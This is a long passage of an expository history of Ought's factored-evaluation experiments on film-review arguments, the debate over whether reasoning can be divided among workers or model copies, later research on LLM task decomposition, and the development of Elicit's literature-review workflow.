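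Ensembling worked best with the 1st percentile, which for seven or eight estimates is nearly the same as the lowest. A single very doubtful judge could therefore make a step fail, and with it the whole claim, even though Ought had introduced ensembling to stop one person's mistake from deciding the outcome. The result also depends on how many people judge a step, because a larger group is more likely to include a skeptic, and Ought did not keep that number constant.

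A comparison of the weakest steps gives somewhat better evidence that the method can work. Ought took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step and looked for trees with a step below 25%. It found nine among the trees with false claims and one among those with true claims. People who had not read the review could therefore sometimes find the faulty step in a bad argument. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reports Ought's summary that the method could identify some invalid arguments but was "brittle in its current form".

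The main cause of this brittleness was that different people gave widely different probabilities for the same claim after seeing the same few lines of evidence. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but it does not help when most judges overlook the same gap, as they did in the tree about the banned film.

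Disagreement of this kind may be hard to avoid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that most methods for dividing up AI supervision assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, even though experts will still disagree about some subtasks. On this view, decomposition is still useful as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. Ought could not tell whether its steps met that condition, because it did not measure how often judges who saw the entire argument would have been right about the main claim.

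### Why they made mistakes

Ought examined the errors under the setting in the table's fourth row, where the 25th percentile had to exceed 50%. It counted nine false claims that judges had accepted, although the precision and recall it reported for that setting imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. Eight of the nine also contained a step that was too complicated. In these steps, a judge had to weigh fine points of wording or work out how a quotation and its rebuttal fitted together, which the trees were supposed to spare people from doing.

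Irony and figurative language caused trouble in three of the nine. One expert claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer was mocking immature adults. One of them had graduated from college, and other details scattered through the review made their age clear. But a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters, and a review might have 5,000. A 300-character quotation would have been enough in some cases, but in others no short extract would have worked, because a reader had to put together remarks from all over the review. Ought described the pattern as a claim that looks more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but is less than 10% likely given the whole review.

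The same loss of context also made true claims harder to defend. The judges rejected 12 of them under this setting, and in six the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Ought cited a review that describes a woman named Ruth enduring a racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. A reader of the full paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence conveys this. The experts were also at fault in eight of the 12, where they made substantial mistakes when building the argument, such as including a subclaim that was more specific than necessary.

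Some of the judges' errors may not have been errors. Ought decided on reflection that three of the nine accepted claims were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the 12 rejected claims was unclear. The correct answer for each tree was only the opinion of the expert who wrote the claim. With only 49 trees, a few doubtful answers noticeably change the scores.

### Depth 1 against depth 2

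The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 matters most for factored cognition. A depth-1 judge checks a claim directly against a few quotations, without dividing the argument further. If decomposition helps, the additional subclaims and judges at depth 2 should improve the verdicts.

Scores were slightly higher at depth 2 than at depth 1, but the difference was very small. The judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones at depth 1, and ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. The two sets of trees were also not identical. Ought said it analyzed only 49 trees, but its counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. It wrote that its results do not show whether the depths differ significantly, and called this one of the most interesting questions for further work.

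Depth 2 did not clearly outperform depth 1, even though it had some advantages. Experts had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Judges assessing a main claim could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims at depth 2, compared with 200 at depth 1, while the rebuttal limit was 200 at both depths. Some of the additional text was standard wording with no useful information, so the difference in useful text was smaller.

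Ought listed other flaws in its study. The experts were its employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, and the same person wrote each claim and the argument for it. Experts may also have been worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, which would have made the judges look better than they were. The claims stayed close to the text, so the results may not apply to anything that requires a longer chain of inference. Ought also changed the instructions slightly during the study. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree and may have remembered things they were not supposed to know. Ought tried to limit this by scheduling people on different trees and discarding judgments from anyone who reported seeing related material.

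Rohin Shah, who summarized the study for the Alignment Newsletter, cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the low accuracy at depth 2. He thought that film reviews might be unusually difficult and that the method could do better on questions with clearer answers. That is plausible, and Ought suggested trying arithmetic next. But success on arithmetic would be less relevant to Ought's purpose, because a question like whether to have eye surgery is more similar to a question about a film review than to an arithmetic problem.

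Ought also compared its judges only with people who saw less. It did not test judges who could freely question one expert, a simpler form of help that might have worked as well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that made a similar comparison, with a modern AI model as the expert. Human judges given extra assistance did no better overall than people who just consulted the model. The result does not carry over directly to Ought's experiments, because the model was already highly accurate, unlike an expert whom Ought had told to defend a false claim. But it does suggest that doing better than guesswork, as Ought's judges did, is a low standard.

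Ought had several ideas for improving the method. Opposing experts could explain what was wrong in their own words instead of only quoting the review, several people could check each main claim before anyone built a tree for it, and the trees could be larger, with simpler steps. Ought had tried none of these when it published the study, and it had already finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

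## Do these experiments show that hard thinking can be divided?

Around 2023, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, commented on Evans's summary of the January 2020 report. He wrote that the results did not look very conclusive and that he could not find the further experiments Ought had talked about. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods that rely on factored cognition. In September 2025 his was still the only comment on the page.

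Ought's staff came closest to answering in August 2022, before he asked. In its public question-and-answer session, Ought recalled that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. It could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought struggled to tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". So Ought had not refuted factored cognition when it stopped, but after two years of experiments it had no result that it trusted to carry over from one kind of question to another.

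### An objection from ordinary work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the outcome had been obvious in advance. In 2022 he published what he called an uncharitable rant, which gave his raw intuitions rather than his considered view. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up thinking. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and Wentworth expected an owner who also knew contract law to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer together. He had seen the same thing with software, where a product designer who could code did far better than a designer working with an engineer. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he knew of no general solution.

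He took Relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that players spent their turns catching up on the notes until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. This account is harsher than Ought's own record, in which three players of Prize Strings built on one another's work. But most Relay problems went unsolved, and a few players took many of the turns.

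Dividing a job is hard because someone has to decide early on what each worker needs to know, and often nobody can tell until the work is well under way. An engineer who commented on the post gave an example from a former job. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once someone realized the customer needed something slightly different. A specialist who saw only the laser question would have found neither solution. The engineer's teams of ten coped by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the project. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

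Wentworth accepted that some work, such as work on a production line, divides well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But people who want to align AI mainly through decomposition have to divide every subproblem they meet, and their plan could fail if even one cannot be divided without missing something crucial.

That is a demanding standard, and it applies to only one use of factored cognition. A tool that helps people decide whether to buy a house would still be useful if it failed on many other questions. Most of Wentworth's examples also involve producing something, whereas Ought had switched to judging in 2019, which let an expert do the undivided thinking. But Wentworth was also critical of judging. He compared debates between AI systems to very long jury trials, and did not think juries were known for reliable verdicts.

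### Copies and colleagues

Wei Dai replied to Wentworth that experience of offices might not apply to copies of one person. Economists' usual explanations of waste inside firms depend on employees wanting different things, but copies would share the same aims, and their labor would be almost free. Dai asked why that would not be enough. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who nearly all wanted the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems.

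Another commenter described a shared house whose members trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating pandemic rules. They stopped negotiating and let each member do as they liked, provided they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Nobody had been cheating before. The price let each member see how much a risk would harm the others, which had been slow to work out by talking. A tree of copies would still have to do this kind of work, even if the copies shared the same aims.

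Rohin Shah argued that AI developers can use much more elaborate procedures than a company can, because a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while a model trained to follow a procedure can be copied. Wentworth accepted this difference, but replied that if so much depends on elaborate procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority. Ought's sessions barely tested them, since the participants in Mosaic never settled on rules that they all followed.

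Shah also argued that size would help. If each copy can ask two subquestions and developers repeat the training 100 times, the final model approximates a tree of 2^100 workers, which could use strategies that no human organization has ever tried. Wentworth saw no reason to expect such size to help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also feared that the claims that reached the top of a very large tree would be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they were true. Ought's claim trees did scarcely better with an extra level, which favors Wentworth's view of size, or at least gives Shah's no support.

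Byun thought that people could argue endlessly over real-world examples for and against decomposition. She was more interested in how researchers should change their minds when results come in, and asked what the field might learn from preregistration, in which scientists commit to an analysis plan before collecting data.

### What would count as failure?

Before anyone played Relay, Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve one Project Euler problem. That came to over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes.

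In another exchange, Shah wrote that he did not expect a small group without automation to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read. He doubted that Ought had expected it either, since Ought had talked from early on about automating decomposition and reusing stored answers to make larger trees possible. He thought Ought looked for tasks on which success would help make the case that a system was safe, rather than tasks on which failure would show that factored cognition could not work. Stuhlmüller had described the early experiments as small and thought that larger ones would be necessary.

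This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it weakens the case for the experiments. Christiano had wanted to test the method on people while there was still time to abandon it, but if people can blame any failure on the size of the group, no failure will persuade them to do so. The defense also fits Ought's ambitions better than the tasks Ought used, because one person can read an SAT passage or a film review in a few minutes.

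A fairer test would use questions on which people who have read everything agree. Practiced judges would then work through trees of increasing depth, with as many small steps as they wanted. If their accuracy stopped rising well below that of the full readers, decomposition would be losing something that more work could not restore. Ought's claim trees came closest to this test, but they compared only two levels of evidence and had no full readers as judges. Even if decomposition clearly failed, another design might do better. Stuhlmüller raised this issue about disappointing debate experiments in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, where he wondered how much of the trouble was intrinsic to supervision with little context and how much came from choices about how people could interact with the models.

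### A million steps

The dispute conflates three claims: that some tasks can be divided, that most important tasks can be divided, and that this can be done without using too many resources. Since 2025, researchers have produced evidence on all three using language models in place of people.

Some tasks can clearly be divided. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out the whole solution failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the last move and the current position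 of the disks. Each copy replied with the next move and the new position, which were then given to the next copy.

Several copies answered each step, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often a sign of confusion. If each reply is right with probability *p*, all the wrong replies agree with each other, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

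p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If *p* is 99.9%, a million moves without voting should produce about 1,000 mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces that to about one mistake in a billion steps, so the whole solution is almost certain to be correct. The real system made no mistakes, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

A vote can fail when most judges overlook the same gap in an argument, as some of Ought's did. By the same formula, if only 30% of judges would notice the gap, a vote that requires a lead of three accepts the faulty argument 93% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes that mistake even more likely.

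Very small steps also kept the cost down, because a vote requires several copies to give identical answers, and they seldom agree on a long series of moves. By the study's cost formula, if copies are 99.9% accurate on each move, having each one make 10,000 moves at a time would cost over 10,000 times as much as having each make one. In Mosaic, by contrast, dividing a ten-minute question made it take at least an hour. But the position of 20 disks fits in a short message and contains everything the next worker needs, which is rarely true of an argument.

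Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the size of the steps, much as Elkins already knew the steps when he taught Affable the lambda calculus. They distinguished carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and tested only the carrying out. They called it the central open question whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or whose division would take too much computation to find. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they also had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results.

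### When nobody supplies the steps

In a mathematical sense, a division always exists. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that a model that can call itself on subproblems can carry out any computation of *T* steps even if each call sees only the input and a set of notes whose length grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Roughly, a call works out the state of one part of the computation at one step by making further calls about the step before.

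Dividing a problem as the theorem describes can still take a lot of work. The chain of calls can be as long as the computation itself, and the system may have to answer the same subquestions repeatedly unless it stores the answers, as Patchwork did. The input also has to be small enough to view at once. Most importantly, the proof starts from a procedure that already solves the problem, and nobody has such a procedure for deciding what career to pursue.

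Models can sometimes find a useful division for themselves. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model write code to search a long text, split it and call itself on the pieces. On four kinds of long-text tasks, this scored a median of 26% higher than a common method that compresses the text as it goes, at a similar cost. But *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models without special training make poor use of a simpler set of tools for handing out parts of a document. The researchers had to teach them strategies, such as combining partial results in a tree when the order of the parts doesn't matter. Skill at writing code may explain much of the success in the 2025 paper.

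The best way to divide a problem also depends on who will solve the pieces. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studied small puzzles in which a system must work out how one list becomes another. For example, 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 becomes 14, 4 if you subtract two from each number, keep the positive results and double them. One model proposes the next intermediate list, and another looks for the operation that produces it. The researchers trained one version of the first model only to copy reference steps, and rewarded another for proposing steps that were easy for the second model. The copying version matched the reference steps more often but led to fewer correct solutions. The rewarded version's steps also let the second model solve some puzzles that it failed even when given the reference steps.

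If this holds more widely, Ought's experiments with people are weaker evidence about models than Ought hoped, whatever the results. A model might succeed with a division that fails for a film buff limited to 400 characters, or fail with one that works for a person. However, the training method would be hard to apply to Ought's questions because it rewards steps based on whether they lead to a program already known to be correct.

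### When one worker does better

Dividing a task can make the results worse, even when the task is divisible. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) essentially ran Relay with models. In one arrangement, a single model worked through a series of subtasks with all the earlier work in view. In the other, a separate worker did each subtask and saw only a short message from the previous worker. The table shows how many percentage points the separate workers gained or lost with three models of increasing strength.

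| Task | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using objects in a simulated home | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Office tasks that depend on exact earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Planning a trip within strict overall limits | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

In the simulated home, the next worker needs to know little more than where the object is. When planning a trip, the workers have to keep the whole trip within its limits, so each worker's choices affect all the others. Isolation helps weaker models because too much text confuses them, while the strongest model can use the details that a short message leaves out. The strongest model did gain slightly from isolation in the simulated home, but that gain disappears when the separate workers are compared with the same model working alone without a prescribed series of subtasks. The model working alone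 succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the separate workers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found an even wider spread of results across 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing the work. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single model at financial analysis, where the parts are fairly separate, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse at planning in a game. Extra workers also tended to hurt once a single model could already solve about 45% of a task. These results are evidence against the claim that most important tasks divide well, at least if planning is typical of important tasks.

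These results count less heavily against iterated amplification. Both studies gave the team and the single model the same budget, whereas Christiano and colleagues required only that ten copies do somewhat better than one, even if they used ten times the computation. Developers who use such a team to produce training examples may be willing to use that much computation, but people who just want an answer usually are not.

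The cost of dividing work depends heavily on the task. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports that once a job had been cut into small enough pieces, nine models did the pieces equally well, from one small enough to run on an ordinary computer to one of the most capable available. Using a small model cut the cost by about a factor of ten. On the one task that did not divide, stronger models still did better. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text each worker processed was lowest with about eight workers. Beyond that, coordination took up a growing share of the effort, and the total cost kept rising. Ought had in mind trees of thousands of workers, but a software team is a poor model of such a tree because its members must keep consulting each other, while workers in the tree never do.

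## Why did Ought turn from experiments to a product?

In 2019, while participants were still judging experts' answers, Ought also tested how much of the participants' work a language model could do. William Saunders led these projects, which used GPT-2. Ought wanted to estimate when it could automate this work, and to keep its human experiments close to what automation would eventually require.

### Teaching GPT-2 to split questions

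The first project used Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that require more than one fact. One example is which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date. To answer it, you have to find out where Rutherford went to school, look up when each school opened, and compare the dates. Ought built a system in which GPT-2 wrote the subquestions, Google supplied an answer to each, and the system combined the answers. It got about 30% of the questions right. Ought didn't report how many it would have gotten right by typing each whole question into Google, so it is hard to say how much the splitting helped.

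The second project used estimation questions like the one about the frog's cells. In each example, a person restated the question as a quantity, named two simpler quantities and gave the rule for combining them. If the frog's volume is 100 cubic millimeters, or 100 billion cubic micrometers, and a typical cell's is 1,000 cubic micrometers, dividing the first by the second gives 100 million cells. Someone can look up the size of a cell without knowing what the estimate is for.

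GPT-2 could learn to write such steps only when all the examples followed this strict format, and even then just 15% of its steps matched the human ones. That figure may slightly understate how many were usable, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would work just as well but would not match. Ought did not report how many of the other steps were usable. It called the results of both projects "initial (weak) evidence" that this kind of training might be promising.

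Ought also tried to estimate how many more examples it would need. Earlier research had found that halving a model's error always takes *k* times as much training data. If *k* is 10, cutting the error to a quarter takes 100 times as many examples. Ought found the same pattern in its own splitting tasks and used estimates of *k* to choose the format for its data. People had to write every example, so a large *k* would have made automation very expensive.

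Byun was not impressed by GPT-2. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview with Elicit's two founders, Byun recalled telling Stuhlmüller that he was wasting his time on a toy, and conceded that Stuhlmüller had been right.

### A tool for forecasters

Ought's experiments with human judges ended in late 2019. In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced new donations and called itself an "unusual research-product hybrid organization", although it still worked mostly with human experts. By summer it had a tool called Elicit, which let people express a forecast by assigning probabilities to a range of possible outcomes.

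To try out the tool, Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland of Ought offered to forecast any number or date that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum asked about, spending up to an hour on each. One reader asked when OpenAI would have earned $100 million from selling access to its models, assuming it ever did. The forecaster split this into several questions and arrived at a median date of April 17, 2022. Ought described the tool as an extension of its work on delegating reasoning. It wanted to learn whether people would let someone else make their predictions, and whether showing a prediction as a curve could reveal disagreements that words obscured.

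Ought (2020) formally introduced Elicit in October as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies on human judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought was interested in forecasts such as Alex Beal's on whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its ruling on abortion rights, if President Trump nominated another justice. Beal split the question into parts and gave each a probability based on beliefs about Trump and the court. Ought had no plans to help with forecasts such as Google's advertising revenue, which the company can predict from past records.

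Ought argued that almost every decision depends on forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on ads needs to predict its revenue with and without them.

A manager using Elicit to predict how many weeks a software project would take could enter a 20% chance of less than 10 weeks, a 50% chance of 10 to 20 weeks, and a 10% chance of more than 30. Elicit then drew the curve and listed other beliefs that followed from these numbers, such as a 20% chance of 20 to 30 weeks. If that seemed too low, the manager could change the entries. Users could also enter percentiles, such as the week by which they were 90% sure the project would be finished. They could leave gaps or enter ranges that overlapped or contradicted each other.

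The manager could attach a note to the range above 30 weeks saying that the lead programmer might leave, and could split the project into design, coding and testing. Elicit kept every version of a forecast, so when the project ended, the manager could look back and see whether the mistake had been to overlook something or to give it too much weight.

### From doing the work to checking it

In 2020, users of Elicit did most of the thinking themselves. Ought planned for Elicit to learn by imitating the reasoning users entered and using their feedback on its suggestions. It would begin with small jobs, such as pointing out inconsistent beliefs or turning a phrase like "most likely above 50" into a curve. Later it would propose a complete decomposition of a question for the user to accept or reject. Eventually machines would do most of the work and people would oversee it. People could check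 any part of the reasoning, even if they could not evaluate the whole.

This last step relied on the same assumption as the film review experiments, and Ought did not claim to have proved it. It wrote that a model trained to imitate people probably won't become much better than they are, and that training by trial and error needs quick results, which long-term forecasts do not provide. To do better than people, Elicit would probably also need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". Ought saw forecasting as useful in itself and as a way to test these methods.

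The 2020 tool could therefore be useful even if factored cognition didn't work. Ought would need factored cognition, or something like it, only when Elicit's suggestions became too complicated for users to judge as a whole.

### What GPT-3 made possible

OpenAI released GPT-3 on June 11, 2020. In an essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, Byun and Stuhlmüller compared it with GPT-2 on a simple word puzzle. The prompt gave definitions of "ratio" (a quotient of two quantities) and "fungible" (freely exchangeable), each followed by the word itself. It ended with a third definition, a person or thing that precipitates an event or change, and the model had to continue the text. GPT-2 produced nonsense such as "A firestorm later", while GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large, produced "Catalyst". GPT-3 needed no special training for the puzzle because the two examples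 were enough to show the pattern.

GPT-3 mattered to Ought because it let users teach Elicit a new kind of step themselves, with a few examples and no programming. GPT-2 had needed a dataset of carefully formatted examples to learn a single kind of step.

In Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (December 2020), Byun invited LessWrong readers to test this. Users defined an "action" by giving a few examples, and Elicit then applied it to thousands of publications or datasets. Byun, who writes on LessWrong as jungofthewon, later gave a simple example in which GPT-3 goes through a spreadsheet of organizations and labels each one a nonprofit, a government entity or a company.

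Elicit already had actions for finding think-tank reports, datasets, and questions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus. Another action split a vague query into more concrete subquestions, a task Ought had tried to teach GPT-2 a year earlier. Ought hoped testers would add more actions, such as listing reasons for and against a claim or finding the key players in an industry. Ought called the new features a research assistant but meant them for forecasters, who have to do research before they can make numerical forecasts.

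An action is a little like a workspace in Mosaic, since the model does one small job with little context. But Ought gave no figures for how often the actions worked, and nobody acted as the opposing expert. Byun suggested a way to check GPT-3's labels. If it had called Harvard a "center for innovation", one could ask it why, then ask whether the same reason applied to Microsoft, and compare the answer with its label for Microsoft. Byun did not expect to build this soon. The check would catch contradictions, but not a bad reason that GPT-3 applied consistently.

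### Ought's reasons for building a product

Ought's founders have given reasons other than disappointing experiments for starting to build a product. Ought did later call the experiments' findings brittle, though, which is some evidence that disappointment led to the change.

In the 2024 interview with Latent Space, Stuhlmüller said that he had always wanted to build tools that help people reason. He tried to start a company towards the end of his time at Stanford, but nobody yet knew how to make machines reason, so he founded a nonprofit to do research until somebody did. Byun joined in 2019 with an idea for a product that would break overwhelming thoughts into small pieces. Byun also thought that a product would affect people's lives more directly than research, which helps them only after someone else has built it into something they can use.

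In August 2022, Stuhlmüller had given reasons more closely tied to the research. Ought had struggled to choose tasks for its human experiments, and a product showed it which ones to study. A product also gave faster feedback and forced Ought to try its ideas in practice, as alignment researchers will eventually have to do. Stuhlmüller thought a product suited Ought unusually well because Ought's approach needed people who cared about good reasoning and wanted to apply it to hard problems. He doubted Ought would have built one if it had worked on a more theoretical part of alignment.

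He also saw a risk that researchers would learn nothing about alignment from the features users want most, and that a bigger model might improve a product more than a better decomposition would. He sometimes worried that Ought would split up tasks that did not need splitting. He expected it would be harder to make good choices about these risks in a for-profit company, which Elicit became 13 months later.

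These are reasons to build a product, but they don't explain why Ought stopped its human experiments when it did. GPT-3 was not the reason, since it came out about six months later. Ought gave no reason when it mentioned in 2020 that the experiments had ended, and the founders' later accounts don't explain the timing either. Byun dated the decision to build a product to the start of 2021, when Elicit had already been public for months, though Byun may have meant the research assistant.

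### Why research replaced forecasting

Byun said in 2024 that Ought had considered building tools for literature review before it chose forecasting, but assumed many other people would build them. It then worked on forecasts of world events, such as whether China would invade Taiwan. After a few months, it realized that people found it harder to do the research behind their beliefs than to turn those beliefs into probabilities. Anyone can type in 5% for an invasion of Taiwan, but it may take weeks of reading to have a good reason for choosing 5% over 15%. GPT-3 could help with many kinds of reading and writing, so Ought decided to build a more general research assistant.

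Stuhlmüller had given much the same explanation in 2022, when someone asked why Ought had abandoned Ergo, its programming library for forecasters. He wrote that for many questions, the bottleneck was the research and reasoning that go into a good forecast. Both founders gave their explanations in hindsight, but they fit what Ought wrote at the time. In its October 2020 post, Ought called research the most time-consuming part of forecasting, and the December beta was an attempt to speed up that research.

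That explains why Ought added research features to a forecasting tool, but not why it stopped focusing on forecasters. *Updates*, the list of posts on Ought's website, has no entries between the October 2020 post about forecasting and the 2022 posts about the research assistant, so Ought did not explain the change there as it happened.

The fullest explanation came in April 2022, in Ought's *Elicit*, which gives five reasons for starting with researchers:

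- Progress in many fields depends on good research, a point that Ought had also made in *What Elicit looks like* (2022).
- Researchers have high standards for reasoning, and Ought wanted to learn from them.
- They often care as much about how someone reached a conclusion as about the conclusion itself.
- Language models could let other people use careful methods that only researchers have the time and training for.
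- Helping novices reach the same judgments as experts might teach Ought how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The last of these reasons continues the experiments with judges and experts. But none of the five compares researchers with forecasters, so they explain why Ought chose researchers better than they explain why it moved away from forecasters.

Ought did give up the feedback that forecasts provide. These eventually turn out right or wrong, and Elicit's users could learn from the results. No later event will show whether a summary of what scientists know about a drug is accurate, so someone has to compare it with the papers. But for the long-term questions that Ought cared about most, a forecast's outcome might come decades too late to be useful.

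Ought spent the first months of 2021 working out what a research assistant should do. Its staff worked alongside researchers and tried out tools for labeling data, finding experts and coming up with good research questions. One early feature, called composite tasks, used GPT-3 to suggest research questions and split each into subquestions. It was the closest Elicit had come to the trees of questions in Mosaic. Byun told Latent Space that the feature hadn't worked and was "kind of overwhelming".

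In March 2021 the host of the Futurati Podcast described Elicit in *GPT-3 and the future of knowledge work*. Users could show it three or four essay topics and get more like them, or ask it for counterarguments to their own position. The team was still working on connecting it to databases of scientific papers.

In the end, Ought let its users decide what Elicit should do. It put almost nothing on Elicit's website about what the tool was for, but people signed up, and Ought used a form to ask them why. Byun remembered everyone answering that they needed help with literature review, though Ought put the figure at around 30% of the researchers who signed up, by far the largest group. Byun first thought that it sounded hard and that Ought shouldn't work on it, but Stuhlmüller thought it was the right kind of problem even if they didn't yet know what they were doing.

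## How did the Elicit research assistant of 2021 work?

By April 2022, Ought had spent about seven months building a literature-review workflow, which became Elicit's main feature. A researcher typed a question and got back a table of papers, each with a one-sentence answer drawn from its abstract. Ought changed the workflow nearly every week. Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) gives the most detailed account of it, describing the version of April 25, 2022.

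### From a question to eight papers

Byun and Stuhlmüller gave the example of a researcher who asks how creatine, a common sports supplement, affects cognition. Elicit dropped words like "the" and "and" from the question and searched for the rest in Semantic Scholar, a free database of scientific papers. The researcher could limit the search by date, keyword or type of study. Elicit then retrieved the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results.

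Elicit ranked these papers by how relevant each title and abstract was to the question, first with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 and then with T5, a Google model that Ought had fine-tuned. It passed the top eight on to the next steps. Ought later explained that it did not favor heavily cited papers because it wanted to show work by a range of authors, famous or not.

Ought wrote that the ranking models could pick out a relevant paper even if it shared no keywords with the question, but they ranked only papers that the keyword search had found. If the question was about cognition, the keyword search could easily miss a paper about memory that never mentions cognition, even though the models might have ranked it highly. Ought planned to search by meaning in the first step too, and was building a search engine for 200 million abstracts to do so.

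Elicit could also find such papers through citations. If the researcher starred a few good results and asked for more like them, Elicit collected the papers that the starred ones cited and later papers that cited the starred ones. These replaced the keyword results, and Elicit ranked them in the same way. Many researchers already follow citations by hand, but the number of papers to read soon becomes unmanageable.

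### A different model for each job

Elicit then filled in the table for the eight papers. Ought counted about ten subtasks in the whole workflow and named five groups of them: search, summarization and rephrasing, classification, extraction, and critique. The table below follows the April 2022 description, so its rows may not match Ought's count. Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci are versions of GPT-3, from smallest to largest.

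| Subtask | What did the work |
|---|---|
| Find papers by keyword | Semantic Scholar |
| Find papers through citations | Semantic Scholar |
| Rank papers by relevance | Babbage, then fine-tuned T5 |
| Write a one-sentence answer from the abstract | Davinci, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples |
| Label the answer as a yes or a no | Fine-tuned Davinci |
| Find the number of participants or studies | A version of Davinci that follows written instructions |
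| Find the treatment and the dose | Fine-tuned Curie |
| Recognize randomized controlled trials | A simple program that looks at which words appear |
| Find criticism of the paper's methods | Ada, then fine-tuned Curie |

Elicit looked for criticism of a paper by searching its citations and showing those most likely to contain criticism of its methods. It could also extract a study's location, population and measured outcome. Researchers could add columns for their own questions. For columns that relied on written instructions, the model received the paper's title, an excerpt and the question. The instructions told it to answer in one phrase or sentence, to say only what the excerpt supported, and to reply that the paper did not mention the answer if it really didn't know.

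Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried the custom columns in February 2022 and described the results in *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for academic discovery*. He was impressed that he could ask for any column, since an older tool had offered only standard ones. But when he asked for the sensitivity of rapid COVID-19 tests (the share of infected people who test positive), one row gave the share who test negative. He also asked whether minimum wages cause unemployment, and added a column for the country of each study. Elicit could not name the country in three cases. Tay attributed this to Elicit reading only abstracts, which seldom mention the country when a study was done in the United States.

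One of those abstracts did contain enough information to identify the country. Elicit had correctly described the people in the study as "poorer working Americans" but did not give the United States as the country. This may have been a side effect of Ought's attempt to make Elicit give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Elicit could not judge a study's quality, so it summarized bad studies the same way as good ones. Researchers had to rely on rough signs of quality, such as the sample size, the type of study and any criticism that Elicit found.

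### Running the steps together

Ought wrote software that treated the workflow as a graph of tasks. Engineers declared which tasks depended on which, and the software ordered the tasks and distributed them across several computers. For example, the one-sentence answers depended on the ranking, because the ranking determined which eight papers Elicit would summarize. After the ranking, Elicit could write an answer for one paper while it looked for the number of participants in another.

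Running queries in parallel mattered because the largest models took more than a second per query. Filling in five columns for eight papers took 40 queries, which would take at least 40 seconds one after another but closer to a second or two all at once. Elicit also showed results as they arrived, so a researcher could read the titles before the answers were ready.

Ought's scheduler for Mosaic had worked on a similar principle, but it had to wait for people to do each step. Language models removed most of that delay, and they could process 1,000 abstracts, a task that would tire a person.

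Adding a new kind of task still took a lot of human work. Ought's staff had to decide what data the task needed and prepare a gold standard, a set of human-written answers for scoring the model. They then paid contractors to write training examples and evaluate the results, and revised the contractors' instructions when the results were poor. Ought hoped eventually to just describe a task, such as recognizing randomized trials, and have a system of models and contractors do the rest.

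### "Capable but unaligned"

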